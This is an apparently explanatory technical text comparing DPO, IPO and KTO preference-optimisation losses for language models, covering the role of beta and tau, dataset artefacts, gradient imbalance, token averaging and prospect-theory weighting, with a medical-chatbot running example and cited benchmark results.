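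In theory, $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose people prefer the warm reply in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.73$, which means a margin $m$ of about $1/\beta$. That is 2 for $\beta = 0.5$, 10 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 for $\beta = 0.01$. With a smaller $\beta$, the model can therefore move further from the reference before the loss reaches its minimum.

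Training usually stops long before that point, and until then $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. At the first step every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $\beta/2$. Cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that first gradient ten times smaller.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested how the two effects combine by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of $\beta$ with a fixed learning rate. Drift was greatest at an intermediate value. The KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, but at the smallest values the model barely moved. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the push on its margin falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The margin at that point is

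$$m_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, even the first push is too weak to move the model from its starting point. The margin peaks when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and declines at higher $\beta$, as expected if $\beta$ acts as a penalty. In this experiment, which used plain gradient descent, $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so the peak was near 0.003, far below the common default of 0.1. Optimisers such as AdamW, which adjust the size of each step, hide much of the effect unless $\beta$ is very small.

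The two roles of $\beta$ help explain why descriptions of it conflict. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes larger values as producing stronger updates and smaller ones as keeping the model closer to the reference, the reverse of the usual reading. The paper's description fits the first steps of training, but not the fully trained model.

At the settings developers normally use, a smaller $\beta$ tends to change the model more, and overall ratings often improve. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), two seven-billion-parameter models generally did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by a model judge, as $\beta$ fell, until the constraint became too weak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for online DPO, which collects new pairs during training. The peak rating rose from 357 Elo points at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122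 at $\beta = 0.002$, though not steadily.

Lowering $\beta$ can, however, reduce accuracy. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the share of 22,267 queries that produced confident hallucinations rose from 7.2% at $\beta = 0.2$ to 7.6% at $\beta = 0.05$. The increase is small, but it could easily go undetected in a win rate. Raising $\beta$ also does not reliably stop a model from getting worse. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), which adds a separately weighted regulariser to a DPO-like loss, found that a larger $\beta$ did not prevent the decline, while more weight on the regulariser helped.

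A developer can't choose $\beta$ by comparing losses, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta m$. A margin of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 50 at $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.474. Kruzhilov trained two models whose validation losses were nearly identical, one with twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate of the other. Their KL divergences differed about threefold, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

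### What the model learns from a pair

Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so any wording typical of the chosen responses can widen the margin. In Tsai and Chen's medical pairs, both the sympathy and the added advice can do this. Differences that vary at random from pair to pair largely cancel out over a dataset, while consistent ones add up.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single feature can give away when two fixed sources write all the pairs. Let the feature occur in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, independently within each pair. A rule that always picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, finds the chosen response with accuracy

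$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

when the feature is more common among the chosen responses. If 90% of soothing rewrites express sympathy and 20% of doctors' replies do, the rule is right 85% of the time. If 80% of the rewrites also recommend another appointment and 10% of the doctors' replies do, that feature is just as good a guide. DPO then has as much reason to teach the model to recommend appointments as to teach it to be kind. Collecting more pairs from the same two sources doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same differences. Such datasets are common: *DCRM* (2025) notes that early DPO work often took the two responses from different people or different models.

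Curci and colleagues tested the consequences on a dataset whose responses came from many models, with a model judge choosing the better one in each pair. They regenerated the responses so that a larger model always wrote the chosen one and a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. With two Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, up from 55% in the original data. Two OLMo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but these could still be told apart by their formatting. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold type and hash marks scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 1 for another pair of models.

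They then trained several models with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. The models learned to order the single-source pairs much more accurately than the original ones, and with wider margins, but training on the single-source pairs gave worse benchmark results. For a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while the single-source versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. A model can therefore produce wide margins just by learning to tell the two sources apart.

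The evidence that style caused these poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and train again. The original dataset also had better labels, because its judge compared the actual responses instead of assuming the larger model had written the better one. To separate the two explanations, the team drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, without a judge. Compared with single-source data, this improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, but the gains were well below those from the judged data. Variety of sources seems to explain part of the gap, and label quality probably explains much of the rest.

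Researchers disagree about how different the chosen and rejected responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that maximises the quality gap and another that prefers minimal differences. Minimal differences seem safer for a developer who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. The chosen response still has to be good, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that its quality affects the results more than the quality of the rejected one. The developer of the medical chatbot could start with warm replies that a doctor has checked, then create the rejected responses by removing only the warmth. Both responses in each pair would then give the same advice, and the developer could also keep their lengths similar.

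### Unequal pull on the two responses

Even with a well-made pair, DPO may change the two responses by different amounts. The gradient gives their log-probabilities equal and opposite coefficients, but equal changes in log-probability are not equal changes in probability. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare how sensitive the loss is to each probability. For a single pair, the two sensitivities have the sizes

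$$s_w = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{P_w}, \qquad s_l = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{P_l}$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the trained model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. The numerators are the same, so the loss is more sensitive to whichever response is less probable.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, consider a chosen response with probability 0.10 and a rejected one with probability 0.02. The loss is five times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability. To widen the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.01, the model can raise the chosen probability from 0.10 to about 0.101 or lower the rejected one from 0.02 to about 0.0198, which is a fifth of the change. The chosen response's log-probability also cannot rise above 0, whereas the rejected response's can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, likewise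 blame the dominant influence of rejected responses for DPO's frequent failure to make chosen ones more likely.

Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO in general leans towards the rejected response, but their formula gives that result only when the chosen response is the more probable of the two. In the running example, the log-probabilities under Model A are −40 for the chosen reply, which is long and warm, and −33 for the rejected one, which is short and curt. The rejected reply is therefore about 1,100 times as probable, and DPO leans towards the chosen reply instead. When pairs set long, warm replies against short, curt ones, the chosen reply may remain the less probable one throughout training.

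Training also changes the probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. To connect the two, Ma and colleagues assume that each response has its own score and that changing one score hardly affects the others. This assumption is doubtful for two replies to the same patient, because they share much of their wording and lowering one score can lower the other.

Attempts to correct the imbalance have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data with Balanced-DPO, a version of the loss that weights the two log-ratios differently. The model scored 0.78 for helpfulness, compared with −0.69 under ordinary DPO, and −4.13 for harm, where lower is better, compared with −1.94. They also tried two simpler corrections that changed only the gradient. One improved both scores, but the other made training unstable and left both slightly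 worse than under ordinary DPO.

Chen and colleagues compared their own correction, AdaDPO, with DPO at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. AdaDPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of them, but its best result was only slightly higher than DPO's, at 48.3% against 46.4%. DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, but the difference was not significant. All these results came from trained scoring models or a model judge, and neither study had people check whether the more balanced models wrote better text.

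## Identity preference optimisation: a fixed target for the margin

DPO's loss keeps falling for as long as the margin grows. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this makes DPO prone to overfitting and propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. IPO uses the same preference pairs and reference model as DPO, but its loss is lowest at one particular margin and rises on either side of it.

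### When one response always wins

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the first. Raising $p$ from 50% to 73% increases the gap by about 1, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, so the two improvements count about equally in reward. If everyone prefers the first response, $p$ is 1 and the gap has to be infinite.

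In the best model under DPO's objective, the odds of the warm reply against the curt one are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two replies. As the gap grows without limit, the curt reply's probability goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model cannot prevent this.

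Small samples often make a preference look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the warm reply, three judges will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and with only one judge every preference looks unanimous. In Tsai and Chen's medical data, the soothing rewrite wins every pair because the data were built that way.

Azar and colleagues think the older procedure, which trains a separate reward model, is less exposed to the problem. In practice the reward model underfits the preferences, so its rewards stay finite and the penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Developers can still stop training early, so the argument applies to the limit of DPO training rather than to a run of ordinary length.

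### From a general objective to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues begin with an objective that covers both methods:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of the responses that the model's own responses are compared with, $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for drift, as $\beta$ does in DPO. Choosing $\Psi(p) = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, gives DPO's objective whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. IPO instead uses the identity function, $\Psi(p) = p$, which gives the method its name.

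A response's reward, written $g(y)$ below, is now its average chance of beating a response from $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes $\mu$ to be the reference model. This chance lies between 0 and 1, so no reward gap can exceed 1 and the penalty always has some effect. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. If patients' choices always follow the three-reply cycle from the first section, and $\mu$ produces the three replies equally often, each reply's average chance of winning is one half, so IPO's best model is the reference model.

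The same algebra as for DPO shows that, in the best model, the margin between any two responses is $\big(g(y) - g(y')\big)/\tau$. Training could minimise the squared difference between the model's margin and this value, except that nobody knows $g$. Azar and colleagues prove that the recorded label can take the place of $g(y) - g(y')$, with 1 for a win by the first response and 0 for a loss. The substitution changes the average loss only by a constant. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the margin $m$ has a target of $1/\tau$, and with the rejected response first, the target is zero. The average of the two squared errors is

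$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The proof requires both responses in a pair to come independently from the same source. Tsai and Chen's pairs break this condition because their responses come from two different sources. A developer can still train on them with IPO, but the proof no longer guarantees that minimising the loss gives the best model for the objective.

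### The two losses at the same margins

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5.

| Margin | DPO loss ($\beta = 0.1$) | IPO loss ($\tau = 0.1$) | IPO's push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 5.007 | 3,025 | up |
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 | up |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | none |
| 50 | 0.007 | 2,025 | down |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 9,025 | down |

The DPO and IPO losses can be compared by the direction in which they push the margin, but not by their size. At a margin of 50, DPO still pushes it up very slightly, while IPO pushes it down strongly. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives gradients for IPO that change sign at the target margin. Beyond the target, IPO lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one.

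*C2-DPO* (2025) interprets IPO's target as a softened label. Under this interpretation, IPO treats each recorded choice as a preference of about 62% to 38% rather than a certainty. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ implies the same 62% at a margin of 5, but its loss keeps falling as the margin grows further.

DPO and IPO differ most clearly on a single pair that many people have judged. If $p$ is now the share of judges who chose the warm reply, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\beta$, and IPO's is lowest at $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

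| Judges who prefer the warm reply | Best margin, DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) | Best margin, IPO ($\tau = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

If 80% of people prefer the warm reply but the dataset records only one judge's choice, IPO's target margin is 5 when it should be 3. This error is much smaller than DPO's, whose target is infinite when it should be 13.9.

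The drawback is that all pairs with a single label get the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on pairs where the preference is slight and weakens it on pairs where the preference is clear. In the medical chatbot's data, a rejected reply that recommends a dangerous dose would get the same target as one that is only a little cold.

### What the target leaves free

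According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's squared loss keeps the model close to the reference because it discourages large changes in the relative probability of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the narrower claim that IPO controls this relative probability but not the probability of either response alone.

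The narrower account fits Models A and B from the first section, which moved the warm reply's probability in opposite directions but reached the same margin of 5. With $\tau = 0.1$, both have an IPO loss of zero, so this pair produces no gradient for either model. IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but it doesn't prevent the likelihood displacement seen in Model B.

Responses outside the dataset are even less constrained. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and data that compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third could have almost any probability. For a chatbot, the third response stands for every reply that the dataset doesn't contain, including garbled and dangerous ones. In practice, starting from the reference model and training briefly probably does more to keep those replies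 rare than the loss does.

A model can also reach the target and still assign the rejected response a higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability. In the running example, the reference model favours the curt reply by 12, and a margin of 5 only reduces this to 7. Making the warm reply more probable would require a $\tau$ below about 0.042. This matters less than it seems to. There are many more ways to word a long, warm reply than a short, curt one, so the model may be warm most of the time even if this particular warm reply is less probable than the curt one.

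### Choosing τ

Halving $\tau$ doubles the target. Suppose only two replies exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers the warm one. IPO's best model gives the warm reply 51% of the time with $\tau = 10$, 62% with $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% with $\tau = 0.1$. The developer can therefore choose any point between the reference model and near-certainty, although a small $\tau$ still removes almost all variety. DPO's loss does not allow this choice in this case.

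The same $\tau$ can also produce different training runs, because researchers scale the loss differently. Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by $\tau$ in their published version. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses $(\tau m - 1/2)^2$, which is the plain squared error multiplied by $\tau^2$. The target is the same in every version, but the strength of the first push on the margin is not:

| Form of the loss | First push, $\tau = 0.1$ | First push, $\tau = 0.01$ |
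|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 10 | 100 |
| Multiplied by $\tau$ | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by $\tau^2$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Lowering $\tau$ can thus make early training faster, slower or neither. AdamW hides much of this difference, as it does for $\beta$ in DPO.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

As written, IPO's margin is a sum over tokens, so reaching the same target requires larger per-token changes in short responses than in long ones. If both responses in a pair have 200 tokens, raising each chosen token's log-probability by 0.0125 and lowering each rejected token's by the same amount gives a margin of 5. With 10-token responses, the changes have to be 20 times as large. In a dataset of mixed lengths, long pairs can therefore reach or overshoot the target while the margins of short pairs have barely changed. The changes can also be uneven across tokens, and a stock opening such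 as "I'm so sorry to hear that" could account for most of the margin.

The alternative is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its response before subtracting:

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This puts long and short responses on the same scale, but it changes the meaning of $\tau$ completely. For two 200-token replies, an averaged margin of 5 equals a summed margin of 1,000. To ask for the same change as a summed target of 5, the developer would need an averaged target of 0.025, which means setting $\tau$ to 20 instead of 0.1.

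Developers can easily switch between summed and averaged IPO without noticing. Many train with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.9.4, TRL averages log-probabilities for IPO "as per the paper" and sums them for DPO. But in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), including Azar, the IPO paper's first author, report that the IPO paper never discussed averaging. The TRL documentation from around version 1.10 equates the setting `beta` with the paper's $\tau$ and gives a default of 0.1, but no longer specifies whether IPO sums or averages. A developer therefore has to check the code of the installed version before copying a value of $\tau$ from a paper.

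Grinsztajn and colleagues tested both versions by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts and scoring the summaries with a reward model. The best $\tau$ was 0.01 for summed IPO (a target of 50) and 0.3 for averaged IPO (a target of about 1.7). These targets differ less per token, because the summaries were roughly 50 tokens long and a summed margin of 50 is then about 1 per token.

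The averaged version's reward rose more slowly at first, then overtook the summed version's before settling at a similar level. During the first one and a half passes through the data, averaging gave higher rewards for summaries of the same length. Later, some summaries from both versions, and from DPO, ended in endless punctuation, and the problem was worse with averaging. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it by reading the summaries after a suspicious rise in length, and the reward alone would not have revealed it. The reward model was also imprecise, agreeing with only about 72% of the human choices in the validation data.

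### Tests with three and four actions

The IPO paper contains no experiments on text. Azar and colleagues solved a two-action case with algebra and ran simulations with three and four actions. These actions are abstract options with probabilities, and involve no prompts or wording.

In the IPO paper's main simulation, the data contained three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The model was three adjustable numbers, one per action. DPO gave A all the probability at every value of $\tau$ tested ($\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$ in DPO), while IPO left the other actions with substantial probability when $\tau$ was large. IPO cannot always reach its target, however. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target margin is 5 for every pair, but if A's margin over B is 5 and B's over C is 5, A's over C has to be 10. The loss is lowest at margins of 3.3, 3.3 and 6.7. If the three actions start with equal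 probabilities, A ends up with 96% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 45% at $\tau = 1$.

The four-action simulation is harder to interpret. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured an action that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure, but their table of preferences doesn't support this. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their total wins, and the action IPO favoured has the most. Something else in the set-up, such as how they sampled the pairs, probably caused the difference.

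Azar and colleagues conclude that these experiments prove IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. That conclusion is too strong for language models, which they leave to future work. The main simulation ran for 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, so the model saw each of the three pairs about 54,000 times, whereas Grinsztajn and colleagues went through their data only twice. DPO's collapse may therefore be much less severe in ordinary training. Unlike the simulated model, a language model also cannot adjust each reply separately.

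Settings from the simulations don't carry over to text either. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a learning rate of 0.01 for reproducing the IPO paper, which is 10,000 times the library's default for DPO training and would probably ruin a language model. The actions in the simulations aren't text, so the results cannot show whether a model held near its target margin writes more fluently or accurately than one trained with DPO.

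## Kahneman–Tversky optimisation: learning from single labelled responses

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users rarely compare responses. They usually read one reply and click thumbs-up, thumbs-down or nothing. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that most data from user logs consist of single responses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for this kind of feedback in *KTO* (2024). Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label, either desirable or undesirable. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

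### Gains and losses in prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky asked people what certain sum of money they would accept in place of a gamble. To describe the answers, they proposed in 1992 that people value an outcome $z$ by comparing it with a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. If $d$ is the distance between the two, the value is

$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad d = |z - z_0|$$

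The median person had $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. For that person, gaining \$100 has a value of 57.5 and gaining \$200 a value of 105.9, which is less than twice as much. This is diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each extra dollar counts for less the further the outcome is from the reference point. Losing \$100 has a value of −129.5, so the loss hurts more than twice as much as the equal gain pleases. This loss aversion explains why many people refuse an even bet to win or lose \$100.

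Prospect theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out, arguing that people never see the full range of replies a language model might give.

### From money to log-ratios

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio of a response, $r_\theta(x,y)$, instead of a sum of money. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

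where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for the two labels and $\lambda_y$ is whichever one applies. A desirable response costs less as its log-ratio rises above $z_0$, and an undesirable one costs less as its log-ratio falls below $z_0$.

KTO uses a logistic function instead of the power function because the exponent $\alpha$ made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point, but only the logistic curve approaches a limit, so increasing an already large gain adds almost no value. A larger $\beta$ makes the logistic curve level off sooner.

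KTO largely drops loss aversion. In Kahneman and Tversky's original function, $\lambda$ multiplies every outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so a desirable response has the same weight on either side of $z_0$. Both weights are also 1 by default, which treats gains and losses equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues halved $\lambda_D$ on a seven-billion-parameter model, so that undesirable examples counted twice as much as desirable ones, close to the human ratio. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling $\lambda_D$ instead lowered it to 45.3.

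The main use of the weights is to correct for unequal numbers of labels. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If a medical chatbot has collected 100 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down ratings, the developer would keep the weight on each undesirable example, $\lambda_U$, at 1 and set the weight on each desirable example, $\lambda_D$, between 10 and 15. Desirable examples then have at least as much total weight as undesirable ones, the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable examples more total weight where avoiding bad output matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

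Reweighting can compensate for a large imbalance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. But *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* reports that KTO failed when only 1% of the desirable examples remained. The model repeated itself, produced meaningless tokens and won only 22.6% of comparisons with the preferred responses in the data. With all the desirable examples and 1% of the undesirable ones, it won 48.3%. KTO is therefore riskier when users give mostly negative feedback than when they give mostly positive feedback.

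Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from one that describes how people judge text. KTO's loss takes its shape from prospect theory, but good results with that loss would not show that readers judge replies as the theory describes.

### The reference point

KTO's $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses. A desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above that average.

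Generating new replies to measure the average would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the batch of examples in use. It matches each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

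Suppose a batch has three examples, and the mismatched log-ratios are 1.5, −0.6 and 2.1. Their average is 1, so $\hat z_0$ is 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correct pairings because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. They acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is biased too.

The estimate $\hat z_0$ rises when the model makes certain wording more likely whatever the prompt. If a medical chatbot starts opening every reply with "I'm so sorry to hear that", sympathetic responses become more likely even after unrelated questions. $\hat z_0$ then goes up, and the warm reply's reward exceeds it by less. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what makes a response desirable, because crude changes bring no progress.

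The loss only partly supports that argument. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so no term in the loss pushes $z_0$ down. A higher $z_0$ only changes which examples have the most influence, by making the push on desirable responses last longer and the push on undesirable ones fade sooner.

Evidence that $z_0$ helps is also mixed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed it at zero, their model scored 4.0 points lower on GSM8K and 3.6 lower on BIG-Bench Hard, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell only from 12.5% to 12.1%. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared KTO with a similar loss that fixes $z_0$ at zero. Each loss did better on two of the four datasets, and training with KTO took up to 60% longer.

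### The running example and the fading gradient

Before training, every log-ratio and $z_0$ are zero, so each response has a loss of 0.5. The table shows scores for Models A and B from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights set to 1.

| | Log-ratio, A | KTO loss, A | Log-ratio, B | KTO loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable (warm) reply | +2 | 0.475 | −2 | 0.574 |
| Undesirable (curt) reply | −3 | 0.401 | −7 | 0.310 |
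| Total | | 0.876 | | 0.884 |

For Model A, the warm reply is 1 above the reference point and costs $1 - \sigma(0.1) = 0.475$. The curt reply is 4 below it and costs $1 - \sigma(0.4) = 0.401$. DPO and IPO cannot distinguish the two models because the margin is 5 in both. KTO slightly favours Model A, which made the warm reply more likely, although the difference is under 0.01 and assumes the same $z_0$ for both models. (The next section returns to what KTO does to the probability of the chosen response.)

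For one response, the size of KTO's push on the log-probability is

$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta u)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta u)\big), \qquad u = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$$

The gradient update raises the probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one. The table shows the part of the gradient that depends on $u$ for a desirable response, with DPO's gradient weight at a margin of the same size for comparison.

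| $u$ (KTO) or margin (DPO) | KTO loss | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to examples the model already handles well. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong, while KTO gives such examples almost no weight.

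This can protect KTO from labelling errors. Suppose a patient clicks thumbs-up on a rude reply by mistake. The click has its full effect at first, because $u$ starts at zero. Once the other examples have made that reply much less likely, $u$ is far below zero and the click has little effect. However, the loss cannot distinguish a mistake from an important example that is hard to learn. If a few desirable replies tell patients to go to hospital at once, and most of the data favour gentle reassurance, KTO may ignore those replies too. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. With $\beta = 0.1$, an example's effect halves when its log-ratio is about 18 from $z_0$, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it halves at about 35.

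A version of KTO with the loss $-\log \sigma$, which keeps learning from badly misjudged examples as DPO does, scored 11.0 points lower than standard KTO on GSM8K and 9.4 lower on BIG-Bench Hard. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 7.4%, compared with 12.5% for standard KTO. On this dataset, ignoring difficult examples seems to have done more good than harm. The exception was TydiQA, a set of questions in several languages, where standard KTO scored 31.2 and the altered version 36.6.

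KTO also treats disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose 55% of judges prefer the warm reply and 45% the curt one, and each judgement becomes a desirable label for the preferred reply and an undesirable label for the other. DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 2.0. With equal weights, a fixed $z_0$ and only these two replies, KTO's loss keeps falling as the warm reply becomes more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage when feedback is noisy, since DPO can leave the minority's choice more probable if the reference model strongly favoured it. They also acknowledge as a drawback that KTO resolves disagreements in favour of the majority. A slight majority can move the model steadily away from brief answers, even if the 45% have good reason to want them.

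### Splitting pairs into single labels

Most public feedback datasets contain pairs of responses, so researchers usually split each pair to use it with KTO, labelling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Tsai and Chen did this with their medical pairs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion of pairs into single labels naive. A pair records only that one response is better than the other, and both may be good. A doctor's accurate but curt reply should rank below an accurate and kind one, but labelling it "undesirable" makes KTO treat it like dangerous advice.

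The label "desirable" can also be misleading. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset whose chosen responses deserve 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones deserve 6. A model that already writes at 9 out of 10 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. KTO aims to make them more likely, whereas DPO can also widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses by making both less likely. This is a practical problem because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

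D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such data and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. On one version of the benchmark, the average change over 18 passes through the data was −2.7 points with KTO and −0.7 with DPO. When the chosen responses were instead Llama's own answers, lightly revised by a stronger model, the average change was +1.5 with KTO and −1.7 with DPO. The two methods ranked the same way in both cases on a second version of the benchmark. However, KTO's best checkpoint on the weaker data scored slightly higher than DPO's, so there is only moderate evidence that weak examples harm KTO more than DPO.

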